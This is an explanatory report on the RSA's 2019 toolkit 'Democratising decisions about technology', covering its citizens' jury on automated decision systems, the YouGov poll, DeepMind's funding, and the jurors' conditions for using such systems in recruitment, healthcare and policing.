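# The RSA's "Democratising decisions about technology" toolkit and its use

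## What is the toolkit, and where did it come from?

The RSA's *Democratising decisions about technology*, published in October 2019, is a guide for organisations that want to involve the public in decisions about artificial intelligence (AI). The RSA (Royal Society for the encouragement of Arts, Manufactures and Commerce) is a British charity. Its researchers wrote the toolkit after holding a citizens' jury in 2018, in which 25 to 29 members of the public heard expert witnesses and answered a set question about computer systems that make or inform decisions about people. The RSA called the project the Forum for Ethical AI. DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, paid for the jury.

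The toolkit is about fifty pages long and has five chapters. Chapter one explains how to design a public deliberation, using the RSA's own jury as an example. Chapter two describes how the jurors learned about AI and lists the questions they asked. Chapter three describes their work on case studies in recruitment, healthcare and criminal justice. Chapter four, "A toolkit for institutions and citizens", sets out the requirements the jurors wanted organisations to meet and some questions they thought other citizens should ask. Chapter five compares citizens' juries with other methods.

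Only the fourth chapter, four pages long, is a toolkit in the ordinary sense. The rest mostly recounts one project. Asheem Singh, who headed the RSA's work on technology and society and co-wrote the report, said at its launch that "we did not start this process with the intention of creating a product". In the Forum's first report, Balaram, Greenham and Leonard's *Artificial Intelligence: Real Public Engagement* (2018), the RSA had indeed promised only that the programme would end with a report. In Singh's account, the jurors' opinions came together in a form that other organisations could use.

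### Automated decisions and citizens' juries

An automated decision system (ADS) is a computer system that makes or informs a decision about a person or a business. It may or may not use AI. A bank's credit-scoring program is an ADS, and so is a program that estimates how likely an arrested person is to reoffend, even if a police officer then decides what to do. Leonard, who wrote the 2018 position paper with two others, suggested thinking of such systems as "prediction engines" that supply a probability, which a human usually then uses to decide whether to grant bail or issue a credit card. The definition is broad, and people may well accept a machine that advises but reject one that decides.

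The RSA uses "deliberation" to mean discussion in which people first learn about an issue and then weigh it together on behalf of their community. In a focus group or an ordinary consultation, by contrast, people only give their own opinions. A citizens' jury is one form of deliberation. The RSA's FAQ for the project borrows a list of deliberation's features from the researcher Claudia Chwalisz. Organisers randomly select a small group from a community and give it a problem with several realistic solutions, none chosen in advance. The group spends several days learning about the problem and debating it, often over two or three months, and aims for a consensus or a compromise. It then makes concrete recommendations, and decision-makers reply to them in public.

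Chwalisz gives a range of 24 to 48 people for a jury, while the toolkit's own description of best practice gives 12 to 24. Academics class juries as mini-publics, a category that also includes citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls. The Data Justice Lab (2022) uses the term for events at which a cross-section of the population discusses a major public issue and draws up guidelines, principles or policies.

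### From two planned subjects to one jury

In its first announcement, the RSA planned a series of citizens' juries on AI in criminal justice and AI in democratic debate, rather than on ADS in general. The announcement has no date, but a comment beneath it mentions a conference on 20 November 2017. It took its examples from the news. Courts in the United States were using algorithms to estimate whether defendants would commit crimes on bail, and the news organisation ProPublica had found that one such algorithm in Florida was particularly likely to flag black defendants wrongly. Cambridge Analytica had used Facebook data to target political adverts during Britain's referendum on the European Union.

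By the time of the 2018 position paper, the plan had become a single jury on ADS. Criminal justice remained as one of the three case studies, but the RSA dropped democratic debate without explaining why. The Forum's standard description of itself reflects the change. In 2018 its examples of machine prediction were reoffending and the political messages likely to appeal to a particular group. In 2019 the second example was instead a job candidate's performance, predicted from a video interview. The RSA did explain that it chose ADS because private firms had used such systems for years and public bodies were now trying them out on tax fraud, school ratings and policing. It also thought that a set question about ADS would yield practical conditions, while a conversation about the ethics of AI at large would stay general.

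The project had one citizens' jury, which met on four days between May and October 2018, and two separate workshops with young people from ethnic minorities. In its later press release for the toolkit, the RSA obscured the change of plan by referring to several "citizens' juries dealing with different contexts".

The RSA drew on its earlier project, the Citizens' Economic Council, for the method. The Council had brought citizens together to discuss economic policy and finished in 2018. Matthew Taylor, then the RSA's chief executive, credited it with persuading the Bank of England to set up citizens' panels, in which each of the Bank's 12 regional agents was to meet 24 citizens twice a year. This was a useful precedent for the Forum because the Bank had changed how it worked after a deliberation it had not organised.

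The toolkit's theory came from the 2018 position paper, in which Balaram and colleagues defined ethical AI as AI whose design and use rest on the public's values, as established through "a deliberative and inclusive dialogue between experts and citizens". The definition is unusual because it requires a procedure, whereas most lists of principles for AI name properties of the system or its use, such as safety or fairness. Under this definition, a safe, accurate and unbiased system would still fall short if nobody had consulted the public about it. One objection is that a well-informed public might endorse something unjust. In a one-line note, Balaram and colleagues reply that human rights and the rule of law set the boundaries of public dialogue. The definition does not reappear in the 2019 toolkit.

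The toolkit drew on an idea from Iyad Rahwan of the MIT Media Lab. Many automated systems have a "human in the loop", a person who can correct the machine and answer for its mistakes. Rahwan proposed putting society in the loop as well, so that the public settles trade-offs such as those between privacy and security, or between rival notions of fairness. Balaram and colleagues argued that public deliberation was an essential part of this. They suggested holding it during the comment period of an algorithmic impact assessment, in which a public body examines the likely effects of a system before adopting it.

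### The YouGov survey

The RSA also commissioned an opinion poll. YouGov questioned 2,074 adults online on 16 and 17 April 2018, a month before the jury first met, and weighted the answers to represent all adults in the United Kingdom. Both RSA reports give the main results. Thirty-two percent knew that AI was being used in decision-making, 14 percent knew of automated decisions in the workplace, and 9 percent knew of them in criminal justice. Sixty percent opposed the use of automated decision systems in the workplace, and the same percentage opposed it in criminal justice.

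The full results, which Balaram and colleagues printed in 2018, cover seven fields.

| Type of decision | Familiar with the idea (%) | Support (%) | Oppose (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | 9 | 12 | 60 |
| Workplace | 14 | 11 | 60 |
| Immigration | 14 | 16 | 54 |
| Claims for social support | 19 | 17 | 52 |
| Healthcare | 19 | 20 | 48 |
| Access to financial services | 40 | 27 | 35 |
| Content and adverts online | 49 | 26 | 28 |

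In the toolkit, the RSA wrote that awareness "drops" from 32 percent to 14 and 9 percent, but these figures are not comparable because they come from different questions. The 32 percent is the share of people who ticked "automated decision systems" on a list of eight uses of AI. For the other figures, YouGov first explained what such systems do, then asked how familiar people had been with the idea of using them for each kind of decision. On that second question, 49 percent were familiar with automated decisions about online content, well above the 32 percent on the first, probably because many people knew the practice but not the name. The 14 and 9 percent figures are low even without the comparison.

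Balaram and colleagues also noticed that support was lowest where familiarity was lowest. The table roughly fits this pattern, but it cannot show that unfamiliarity causes the opposition. The least familiar uses also have the most at stake for the person concerned, such as bail, a job or entry to the country, and people may oppose them for that reason. When YouGov asked for people's two main worries, 61 percent chose AI's lack of the empathy that important decisions require, a worry that better information would not obviously remove.

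At the launch the RSA concluded that a programme of public engagement could improve these numbers significantly, but the survey only modestly supports this. YouGov asked what would make people more favourable to ADS and allowed multiple answers. The most common answer, at 36 percent, was a right to an explanation of how the organisation had reached its decision, followed by penalties for organisations that failed to monitor their systems properly, at 33 percent. No more than 26 percent chose greater public engagement by government or companies, and 29 percent said that nothing in particular would help. The RSA also held a jury because a poll cannot measure how several days of deliberation would change the same people's views.

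### Whom the toolkit addresses

The RSA wrote the toolkit for firms and public bodies that build or buy ADS, and named the NHS, the criminal justice system and employers as most in need of it. It argued that firms feel unable to take the time for serious consultation because they are racing competitors to launch products, and that public bodies feel the same because they are short of money and under pressure to put efficiency first. The toolkit was also meant for citizens, who the RSA said were excluded from the debate about AI ethics because it took place among experts, in academic journals and at industry events.

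This is plausible, though the RSA offered no interviews with firms or officials to back it. Doteveryone, a charity that studied technology's effects on society, talked to practitioners of public engagement and gave a partly different explanation in *The public shaping the impacts of tech* (2018). It put cost first among the problems. A two-day set of citizens' juries could cost between £20,000 and £50,000. It also found that people in the field talked a lot about methods but rather little about why they were consulting the public or what would happen afterwards.

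The RSA appealed to these organisations' self-interest as much as to principle. People who feel like victims of a technology may resist it and lose its benefits. The toolkit's example is Care.data, an NHS England scheme for sharing patient data that most experts supported. NHS England had to shelve it after widespread condemnation of how little the public knew about it or had agreed to it.

### DeepMind's part and the question of independence

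DeepMind's support came through its Ethics & Society unit. In *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, Legassick and Harding (2017) wrote that the unit aimed to help the people who build AI act ethically and to help society anticipate and direct AI's effects. Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups, but one of them is still secret* (2017) pointed out that nothing indicated the unit would examine DeepMind's own work, while the company was facing criticism over its access to NHS patient data.

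A reader commenting on the RSA's first announcement asked how independent the project was from DeepMind and Alphabet. The question was reasonable, since the announcement described the RSA and DeepMind as co-producing a series of events. The RSA replied that its own team ran the project independently and would set up an advisory board with no ties to DeepMind, Google or Alphabet. It later added that it kept editorial control, that DeepMind could offer views like any other stakeholder, and that the advisory board assessed the jury's materials and format. An annex to the toolkit describes DeepMind as the jury's commissioner, with "no role in the process of devising or delivering the jury".

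These safeguards cover what the jurors heard, who ran the sessions and who wrote up the results, which are the points where a sponsor could most easily bias a jury. None of the board's nine members came from DeepMind or Google, but three worked for Accenture, Samsung's AI centre and a venture capital firm, so the board was not independent of the technology industry as a whole.

It is unclear whether DeepMind helped choose the jury's question. In the toolkit's table of best practice, a commissioning body stays out of the delivery of a jury but takes part in setting its question. DeepMind would therefore have had a say in the question if it was a commissioner in that sense, but not if it had no part in devising the jury. The RSA attributes the question to its research team and the focus on ADS to consultation with the advisory board, but does not explain what it means by "commissioner". The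 scope was also comfortable for an AI company. The question asked under what conditions, "if any", it was appropriate to use ADS, which allows the answer "none", yet Balaram and colleagues wrote beforehand that the jurors "will not be weighing in on whether these systems should be used".

The terms of the funding are also unclear, and the toolkit gives no sum. DeepMind wrote in *We want AI to benefit the world, so we must be thoughtful* that it had "supported" the RSA and others to carry out public discussions and citizens' juries, and that it had given "unrestricted financial grants" to several universities. Only the universities' money is expressly described as unrestricted, though the difference in wording may not be significant. The partners' networks also overlapped. The toolkit lists Simon Burall, who chaired the advisory board, as a senior associate of Involve, a British charity for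 public participation. Involve and DeepMind jointly ran three roundtables on AI ethics in autumn 2018, while the Forum was still under way.

None of this is evidence that DeepMind influenced the result, and the jurors' recommendations are evidence against it. They asked for independent external audits and a legal requirement to explain decisions, both of which would impose costs on companies that develop AI.

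## How does it tell an organisation to run a public deliberation?

In the toolkit's first chapter, the RSA divides a citizens' jury into four steps: define the problem, select the jury, deliberate, and act on the answer. It also compares its own jury with best practice, which it drew from the work of Involve and others.

The four steps come from a diagram that Balaram and colleagues published before the jury had finished. The RSA reprinted it almost unchanged in October 2019, with an event in autumn 2018 still listed as upcoming. The diagram therefore shows what was planned, and the RSA's comparison with best practice is a better guide to what happened.

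| | Best practice, according to the RSA | What the RSA did |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 12 to 24 people | 29 recruited, 25 to 29 taking part |
| Selection | Usually random, broadly matching the community | A market research company recruited to quotas |
| Length | 2 to 7 days, consecutive or at intervals | 4 days, in three sessions |
| Facilitation | Independent professionals | An independent lead facilitator, with RSA staff in support |
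| Evidence | Witnesses covering the main perspectives, ideally overseen by an independent advisory group | 24 witnesses, chosen by the RSA with help from an advisory group that it had selected |
| Final report | Jurors usually provide one | The RSA wrote it, from summaries agreed with jurors |
| Payment | About £80 to £120, plus expenses | £355 over the three sessions, plus expenses |

### Defining the problem

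The RSA's jurors had to answer the question "Under what conditions, if any, is it appropriate to use automated decision systems?" It hung on the wall at every session, and facilitators pointed to it when the conversation drifted.

The RSA's question is short and open, and needs no technical knowledge. It is also very broad, covering every system in every sector, and no organisation was waiting for the answer before making a decision. The RSA's *How to run a citizens’ assembly* (2020) gives stricter advice. The RSA wrote this handbook with Involve and two other organisations after they had helped three English councils run assemblies. It recommends matching the question to what the decision-maker will actually decide, stating the trade-offs, and testing the wording on ordinary residents. A police force following this advice would ask about one system it was thinking of buying, and might name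 the trade-off between finding more suspects and stopping more innocent people. The RSA partly made up for the breadth of its question by giving the jurors case studies from three sectors.

### Selecting the jury

The RSA gave its recruitment agency a list of quotas. The jurors were to come from nine regions across England and Wales, with slightly more from the densely populated ones, and half were to be men and half women. At least 20 percent, or six of the 29 jurors, were to be from ethnic minorities, and the same minimum applied to people with a disability. The jury also had to include a range of ages and social backgrounds, and a mix of positive, neutral and negative attitudes to AI. A jury made up mainly of enthusiasts would be little use for finding out what worries people.

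A jury of 29 is larger than the RSA itself describes as best practice. The Jefferson Center, the American organisation that developed the method, recommends 15 to 24 people because quieter jurors get drowned out in a bigger group. The five extra people probably did little harm, since the jurors worked partly in small groups.

How jurors are selected matters more. The RSA describes them as "randomly selected" in its diagram, but doesn't explain in the toolkit how the agency found them. Hiring an agency is normal, and Involve's *Citizens' Jury*, a guide to the method, allows £3,000 to £7,000 for it. But an agency could fill all the RSA's quotas with people who regularly volunteer for paid research. Chwalisz, writing for the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, explains that random selection gives nearly everyone an equal chance of being invited and helps keep vested interests from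 dominating.

The councils in the 2020 handbook used a two-stage lottery. Organisers posted about 10,000 invitations to randomly chosen households, and interested people registered and gave some details about themselves. The organisers then drew one group at random from all the possible groups that matched the local population. If 20 percent of residents were aged 30 to 44, for example, so were 20 percent of the group. This method still misses people who never answer letters, but an organisation can at least explain how it chose everyone. The RSA lists recruitment among the things that may have influenced its jury and notes that market research companies use different methods, but it does not suggest what an organisation should ask a company before hiring it.

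The RSA is also inconsistent about whether the jurors were representative. In the toolkit, it calls the participants "representative of society" in one place and, more accurately, "not strictly representative" in another. In its FAQ, it sensibly explains that jurors represent their community because they think beyond their own interests, but are not a statistical sample of it.

### Deliberating

The jury met from the evening of Friday 11 May 2018 to Sunday 13 May, and again on Saturdays 2 June and 13 October. The RSA usually counts this as four days, though Singh (2019) counts three and a half. The long first weekend gave the jurors time to get to know one another and concentrate on a difficult subject.

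Nineteen weeks passed between the second session and the third. The RSA admits that its timetable may have influenced the deliberations and suggests that future commissioners consider whether it was the best one. Involve says that a long break can reduce a jury's momentum and attendance, and that one remedy is to pay people more for the final meeting. The RSA paid more for October than for June, but does not say the break was the reason. It also does not give attendance for each session, so the effect of the gap is unknown.

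The jurors heard from 24 expert witnesses, an average of six a day, and could question them. That is more than at the three council assemblies, which each had 15 to 20 speakers over four days. Without a timetable, it is impossible to tell how much time the RSA's jurors had left to talk among themselves.

The balance of the evidence is also hard to check, because the toolkit names only four of the witnesses. Those it identifies were all professionals. The 2020 handbook recommends also inviting people with personal experience of the issue, which here might mean someone an automated system had turned down for a job.

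Diane Beddoes, an experienced independent facilitator, helped to design the sessions and led them. She trained RSA staff to stay neutral, and they then supported her in the sessions. This explains why Singh could describe the jury as externally facilitated while the RSA told the press that it had facilitated the project itself. The organisers also set aside time for jurors to examine their own biases.

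RSA staff took the notes as well, and the RSA admitted no outside observers because it wanted the jurors to speak freely. The same organisation helped to guide the discussions, recorded them and interpreted them. It also publicly advocated deliberation, so it had an interest in the jury's success. The record may still be accurate, but an outside note-taker would have been a simple precaution.

The RSA's main safeguard was to summarise each session and present the summary at the start of the next, when jurors could correct it. This is a good procedure and easy to copy, but it could not work for the October session, which was the last. The RSA writes that jurors agreed the summaries, but does not explain how they agreed the last one or whether they saw the final report before it came out a year later. It acknowledges that the facilitation team's synthesis shaped the record, and suggests that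 another jury could keep its own. In 2020, the RSA and its partners went further, recommending that participants write the report, or that it at least use their words, and that it include the reasoning behind each proposal.

### Acting on the answer

In the fourth step, decision-makers reply publicly. According to the plan, the jurors would reach their conclusions in June and put them in a statement. The RSA would test the conclusions in its two workshops, then bring the jurors back in October to hear what decision-makers thought.

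The order changed, and the workshops took place in November 2018 and February 2019, after the October meeting listed in the toolkit as the jury's last session. The jurors therefore could not take account of what the workshop participants said. The toolkit contains the RSA's account of the jurors' conditions, but no statement from the jurors themselves.

A bigger difficulty is that the RSA had no power to carry out the recommendations. Balaram and colleagues wrote that the organiser of a dialogue does not commit itself to acting on the results, but that if nobody else acts on them, it should tell the citizens why. *What is a Citizens' Jury?*, a guide from the Australian research foundation newDemocracy, says the authority that convenes a jury should at least promise publicly to respond, preferably promise to trial the recommendations, and ideally agree to implement them. A charity cannot make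 such promises for the police or the NHS, but an organisation consulting the public about its own system can, and it should do so before it recruits participants.

### What it costs

The toolkit gives no total budget, but it lists the jurors' payments. Each juror received £175 for the first weekend, £80 for the June session and £100 for the October session, or £355 for attending all three. At that rate, payments come to £8,875 for 25 jurors and £10,295 for 29.

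An organisation that budgeted only for the payments listed in the toolkit would run out of money early. Adding Involve's estimate for recruitment brings the total to about £12,000 to £17,000, before staff, facilitation, and the travel, accommodation, breakfast and lunch that the RSA also paid for. Involve puts the average cost of a complete two-day jury at £15,000 to £20,000, so a four-day jury with members from all over England and Wales probably cost considerably more. The government gave each of the three councils £60,000 to run a four-day assembly, not including support from the RSA and its partners.

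### Teaching people about AI

The toolkit is more useful on how to explain the technology. Before turning to computers, the RSA asked the jurors, in small groups, how they made their own decisions: what information they used, how they weighed the consequences, and how they would explain a decision if asked. The facilitators' prompts contrasted choosing a bank for a savings account with deciding whether an elderly parent should go into residential care.

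Jurors readily agreed that no way of making decisions is infallible, and they found it hard to say how confident they needed to be before acting on a decision. These reflections gave them something to compare machines with. People who have just described their own hunches and mistakes are less likely to judge a computer against a standard of perfection, and they have already begun to think about what an explanation is.

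The jurors then heard definitions. Jess Montgomery of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, compared an algorithm to a recipe. An ordinary program needs every ingredient and cooking instruction, whereas a machine learning system can work out how to solve a problem if it has enough data. Another comparison was that rules for automated systems might develop over time to keep people safe, as building regulations did. The RSA found that jurors understood analogies and practical applications much faster than abstract talk about data, and that they drew on stories from their own lives. Some jurors, particularly older ones, still struggled with the idea that a machine could learn without step-by-step programming, because they could not see how anyone would keep control of it.

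Jurors also tried some AI for themselves. They used AutoDraw, which guesses what a person is drawing, and the voice assistant Siri, and read a chapter of Harry Potter written with a predictive text keyboard. The RSA noticed that this calmed some jurors' fears of general AI, because they saw how difficult it was to perfect even one narrow application. AI has improved enormously since 2018, so reassurance based on the flaws of those systems would not have lasted. The exercise is still worth copying, but an organiser today should use current systems and let jurors draw their own conclusions.

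A night to absorb what they had heard also helped the jurors, who were much more confident on the second full day and asked the experts harder questions. The RSA recommends leaving plenty of time to reflect between intensive sessions.

The RSA suggests holding an early session on jobs so that the subject does not crowd out the main question. Anxiety about machines replacing workers came up throughout, and some jurors needed "constant reassurance" that ADS was there to support people at work. An early session is reasonable, but a facilitator's reassurance can become an argument for the technology, and the effect on jobs is surely relevant to when its use is appropriate. The jurors evidently thought so, since their conditions include policies to protect people from unemployment caused by ADS. It would be better to give the early session to witnesses who disagree about jobs.

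All these lessons are based on what the organisers observed. Balaram and colleagues had planned to survey the jurors to find out what difference an informed dialogue made, but the toolkit reports no results from such a survey. The RSA writes only that the process "seemed to assuage" some of the more alarmist concerns.

### Adapting the design

The RSA sets out three questions for designing a deliberation and does not expect every organisation to copy its jury. The answers depend on whether the aim is to understand public opinion, generate ideas, break a deadlock or increase participation.

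The first is who needs to be involved. The RSA suggests starting with the people the technology will affect, and asking whether one conversation is enough. Twelve people from one region might settle one matter in a week, while another matter might need 100 people from across the country, meeting several times a year.

Organisers then have to decide what evidence to provide. If participants need technical knowledge before they can make recommendations, the design must include a learning phase, for which the organisers choose witnesses, activities and perhaps homework. Because an organisation may be biased in presenting its own technology, the RSA recommends an independent facilitator and an advisory group.

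The RSA considers the third question, how the results will be used, potentially the most important. Organisers should know whether they are consulting people at the design, creation or application stage of a system, and how the answer could improve it. Ignoring the results could damage public trust. This advice is good but brief, and although the RSA promises more later in the toolkit, it adds very little.

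In the last chapter it compares the jury with three other methods.

| Method | Purpose | How it works | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future search | Insight and trust | A large group of people with power or knowledge discusses past experience, the present and an ideal future, then agrees on common ground | Strong commitment from participants; rich discussion | Takes much time and money; needs follow-up; outsiders may not share the enthusiasm |
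| Appreciative enquiry | Insight and trust | A core group builds a vision from what has worked before, designs changes, and checks with others that they are feasible | Involves the community; encourages partnership | Loose method; less attention to the problem; relatively few people |
| Citizens' jury | Trust and governance | A small group questions experts over several days and answers a set question | Can handle technical problems; extended deliberation | Few participants; organisers often frame the question from above |
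| Citizens' assembly | Trust and governance | A larger group learns, deliberates and decides, with a looser method | High profile; brings decision-makers face to face with citizens | Complex, slow and costly; may look like a token exercise |

The choice between these methods depends on the organisation's purpose. A school that wants to know where AI would most help its pupils has no proposal to judge yet, so it could use appreciative enquiry. A council that must set rules for a benefits system needs an answer to a particular question, so a jury or an assembly would suit it better. The toolkit is less helpful for choosing between a jury and an assembly, because it doesn't give typical sizes or costs for an assembly. The 2020 handbook gives both. Councils in the UK have tended to recruit 45 to 60 people, and the handbook recommends allowing at least five months.

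The RSA admits in this table that top-down framing is a limit, and this limit applies to its own jury. The organisers set the question, which may not have been the one that mattered most to the jurors. Two of the three questions the RSA suggests for future juries, including whether to permit ADS in criminal justice, invite a yes or a no. The 2020 handbook advises against such questions, which leave a group little room to work out conditions or compromises.

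### Its value as a manual

An organisation could not run a jury from the toolkit alone. The toolkit contains useful prompts and sound principles, but no full timetable, facilitator's script or total budget. The 2020 handbook links to an indicative budget, a breakdown of timings and detailed plans for each session. Another guide, from DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, allows at least two months to secure a commitment from the authorities and design an assembly, and a further two for the selection lottery. The toolkit gives the dates of the RSA's sessions, but not the time spent preparing for them.

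The toolkit's most serious omission is a procedure for recording disagreement. The RSA describes views as those of "some citizens" or "many jurors" and never reports a vote, so readers cannot tell whether all 29 jurors or a bare majority supported a condition. Other organisers have used simple methods that the RSA could easily have adopted. newDemocracy recommends requiring 80 percent support for a final decision, and its reports can note minority views. In two juries on explaining AI decisions, held in early 2019, jurors voted individually online after each scenario, according to HeRC, a health research centre in Manchester.

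The toolkit's advantage over the general guides is that it deals with AI. It has exercises on human decision-making and long lists of questions that jurors asked about data, regulation and appeals, and the handbook has no equivalent of either. The questions show an organiser what witnesses should be ready to answer. An organiser would do well to plan the event with the handbook and prepare the sessions with the toolkit.

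## What conditions did the jurors set, and how well supported are they?

The jurors answered the RSA's question with a list of conditions, which they developed largely by examining how ADS is used in recruitment, healthcare and criminal justice. They trusted hospitals with ADS far more than they trusted the police, but they did not reject it outright in any of the three areas.

The RSA gave the jurors three terms: transparency, explainability and clarity. A system is transparent if people know that an organisation is using it, and how. It is explainable if the organisation can share its logic in a form most people understand. Clarity covers what a decision means for the person affected, who answers for it, and how to complain or appeal. For example, a bank might tell a customer that a computer had scored her loan application and that her short credit history had counted against her. That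 would provide transparency and explainability, but without clarity she wouldn't know whether she could ask a manager to review the decision.

### Recruitment

An employment lawyer who specialised in discrimination told the jurors how firms use software to decide whom to interview or hire. A program is more consistent than a recruiter, whose judgement can vary with the time of day, but it may learn an employer's existing biases. The lawyer also described HireVue, a video interviewing product that analysed candidates' voices and faces and compared candidates with the employer's current employees.

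Some jurors liked the consistency. Others said they could not judge such a system without knowing how its makers had trained it. They doubted the behavioural science behind HireVue, and asked who decides what a "top performer" is and whether a mostly white and male company would favour white men. They wanted to know the criteria behind a candidate's score, to guard against bias and to give rejected applicants useful feedback. With the lawyer's help, they recognised that ordinary recruitment may not be very transparent either, and that candidates who know too much about the criteria can game them.

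In a later session, jurors discussed what explanation a rejected job applicant should get. The RSA ran the session with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, and the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator. Jurors wanted specific feedback in simple language, and they expected it sooner than a human recruiter would give it. Some also wanted a link to technical details. Jurors favoured an outside body to set guidelines and oversee employers, especially those that bought a system from another company and might not know how to manage it.

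Jurors were more favourable towards ADS for pay rises and promotions than for hiring. One preferred it because she believed her employer was discriminating against her because of her age. They were comparing ADS with a line manager deciding alone, so their preference may reflect distrust of managers more than trust in machines. The lawyer pointed out that the same system could indicate whom to dismiss, but the toolkit does not record whether this changed anyone's mind.

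### Healthcare

Johan Ordish, a policy analyst at the PHG Foundation in Cambridge, presented several medical uses of AI. He focused on InnerEye, which marks out anatomy on CT scans to help doctors find and treat tumours. InnerEye impressed the jurors, as did iKnife, which helps surgeons tell cancerous tissue from healthy tissue. They were more sceptical about automating NHS 111, the health service's telephone advice line. The RSA attributes their generally favourable response to their trust in the NHS and its regulators, and to their awareness that the NHS is short of money.

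The jurors still wondered whether a cautious system would diagnose disease that wasn't there, and whether the NHS might use ADS to decide which patients were worth an expensive treatment, disadvantaging older people. Ordish replied that NHS staff already make similar decisions, and asked why a machine's help made them less acceptable. Jurors also worried that data they had shared with the NHS might reach insurers.

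The RSA then presented jurors with a hypothetical system that predicted whether a patient would benefit from a particular treatment. Jurors found this more contentious because some patients would lose out. They wanted the patient to hear the decision face to face from someone capable of empathy, and to learn the policy behind it, the alternatives and how to challenge it.

This change of mood suggests that the example mattered as well as the sector. The YouGov survey, in which 48 percent opposed ADS in healthcare, used the example "what treatments to prescribe", which is closer to the hypothetical case than to InnerEye. The jury's broad support for AI in the NHS therefore doesn't amount to approval of whatever system a hospital is considering.

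Jurors generally put accuracy ahead of explanation in healthcare, provided that the data were robust and unbiased. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) found the same preference in two later juries that recorded votes. The RSA's jurors wanted regular audits, and a warning if predictions were less reliable for groups with few people in the data. They also asked for human oversight more insistently in healthcare than in any other sector, so their confidence in the NHS probably came more from its staff than from its software.

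### Policing

The main criminal justice case was the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, used to estimate whether people it had arrested would reoffend. Sheena Urwin, the force's head of criminal justice, presented it alongside Marion Oswald, an academic who had helped write a framework for police use of such tools.

HART sorted people into low, moderate and high risk. Those at moderate risk were eligible for Checkpoint, a programme in which they signed a four-month contract and avoided prosecution if they kept to it. Most of the tool's 34 variables were about past offences, but they also included gender and postcode. The tool was a random forest, a model that combines the results of many decision trees, each of which sorts people using a series of questions about their data. A custody officer made the decision, taking the result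 into account.

Jurors asked whether officers could overrule HART, whether it would replace them, and how accurate it should be. The toolkit gives HART's accuracy as 62 percent. This figure comes from a test on just under 15,000 custody events from 2013, reported in *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018). HART put people in the right group 62.8 percent of the time but identified only 52.7 percent of those who turned out to be high risk.

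To judge whether this was good enough, the jurors needed to know how well officers did without the tool, but that comparison came too late for them. *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* (Thompson, 2022) reported on a study of people arrested in 2016 and 2017, in which HART was right 53.8 percent of the time and custody officers 52.2 percent. Random guessing among three groups would be right only a third of the time, so the campaign group Fair Trials was unfair to liken HART's score to flipping a coin in *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police*. Still, HART's advantage over the officers was very small.

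The jurors were right to worry about postcodes. Fair Trials quotes a 2017 study of HART that described a possible feedback loop: if police concentrate on the areas with the highest forecast risk, they will arrest more people there, and when those arrests are used to build the next version of the model, its forecasts will draw still more police to the same places. Durham had also used profiles from the data company Experian that attached labels such as "Asian Heritage" to postcodes. According to the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch (2019), Durham dropped the profiles in 2018, less than three weeks after the group exposed their use. The toolkit doesn't mention these profiles, though it does mention the postcodes.

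The jurors were more hostile to facial recognition, which they discussed in later sessions, than to HART. Police in London and South Wales were trying it out on crowds. The RSA writes that the South Wales system mistook innocent people for suspects "91 percent of the time". This means that 91 percent of the system's alerts were wrong, not that it flagged 91 percent of innocent passers-by. When cameras scan thousands of faces for a handful of wanted people, even a small error rate can produce more false alerts than true ones.

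The jurors objected mainly because they thought the police were institutionally racist and that this would affect how officers used any system, however accurate. Some accepted that facial recognition might reduce biased stop and search, but they thought it more likely to make racial prejudice worse. They also asked why the police should screen people who had done nothing wrong.

### The workshops with young people

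The RSA held two workshops on facial recognition, separate from the jury, at Goldsmiths and at Hackney Community College in London. They involved over 20 young people from ethnic minorities, mainly men, whom the technology was especially likely to affect. A jury that roughly mirrors the population has few members from any one minority, and the RSA thought that group discussion would drown out their particular experience. Each workshop lasted two to two and a half hours and included a session on people's rights during stop and search. Adam Elliott-Cooper, who had worked with community groups that scrutinise the misuse of police power, helped design the workshops.

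Most participants described their dealings with the police as negative and felt that officers stopped them because of racial stereotypes. They also had reason to worry about accuracy. The toolkit cites a study of three commercial products that were almost perfect on light-skinned men and least accurate on darker-skinned women, with a gap of up to 34.4 percentage points. Several participants thought the police should not use the technology unless it was perfect. One remarked that it was easy to accept 70 percent accuracy "if you're never at risk of being stopped and searched". A couple thought a fully accurate system might be fairer than officers because it would screen everyone alike. Others replied, in effect, that a biased institution could still discriminate by choosing whom to put on the database.

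The participants shared the jury's main concern about the police and spoke from more direct experience. This supports what the jury concluded about facial recognition, but not the jury's conditions in general, because the toolkit does not report that the workshops discussed them. Elliott-Cooper's background probably helped participants speak frankly, though it may also have focused the conversation on police misconduct.

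### Explanations that people can use

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have led to a different decision. An employer might tell an applicant that one more year's experience would have earned her an interview. Jurors liked such explanations in recruitment because applicants can act on them. However, a patient cannot change his genes, and an arrested person cannot change her criminal record or easily move to a different postcode. One juror said that what matters in medicine is "acceptance of the decision".

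Jurors wanted people assessed by HART to receive a description of Checkpoint and its eligibility rules, the data HART had used, and the main reasons for their risk category. The reasons are hard to provide because HART contained more than 4.2 million decision points, which Oswald and colleagues warned would take a huge amount of time to understand fully.

The jurors' distinction works well for advice but less well for appeals. "You would have qualified at a different address" is useless as advice and probably insulting, but a lawyer challenging the decision would want to know it. A police force could leave such statements out of its letters and still supply them for an appeal.

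### The conditions, stage by stage

In the toolkit chapter, the RSA sorts the jurors' conditions into three stages and then condenses them into a figure with seven points. The table compares the two.

| Stage | Condition in the chapter's text | In the figure? |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Training data free of bias, with enough examples from minority groups | Yes |
| Design | No more data than the system needs | Yes |
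| Design | Only anonymised data shared | Yes |
| Design | Protection against hacking | No |
| Design | Human in the loop: the system predicts and a trained professional decides | No |
| Creation | Policy and law that set out who is responsible for testing, monitoring and audit | Yes |
| Creation | Independent external audits | Yes |
| Creation | A back-up in case of malfunction | No |
| Creation | Protection for people at risk because of their race, religion or postcode | Partly |
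| Application | Safeguards in proportion to the possible harm | Yes |
| Application | A legal requirement to explain decisions, and a right of appeal | Yes, as examples |
| Application | Clear public information about when and how the system is in use | No |
| Application | Staff training, including in ethics | No |
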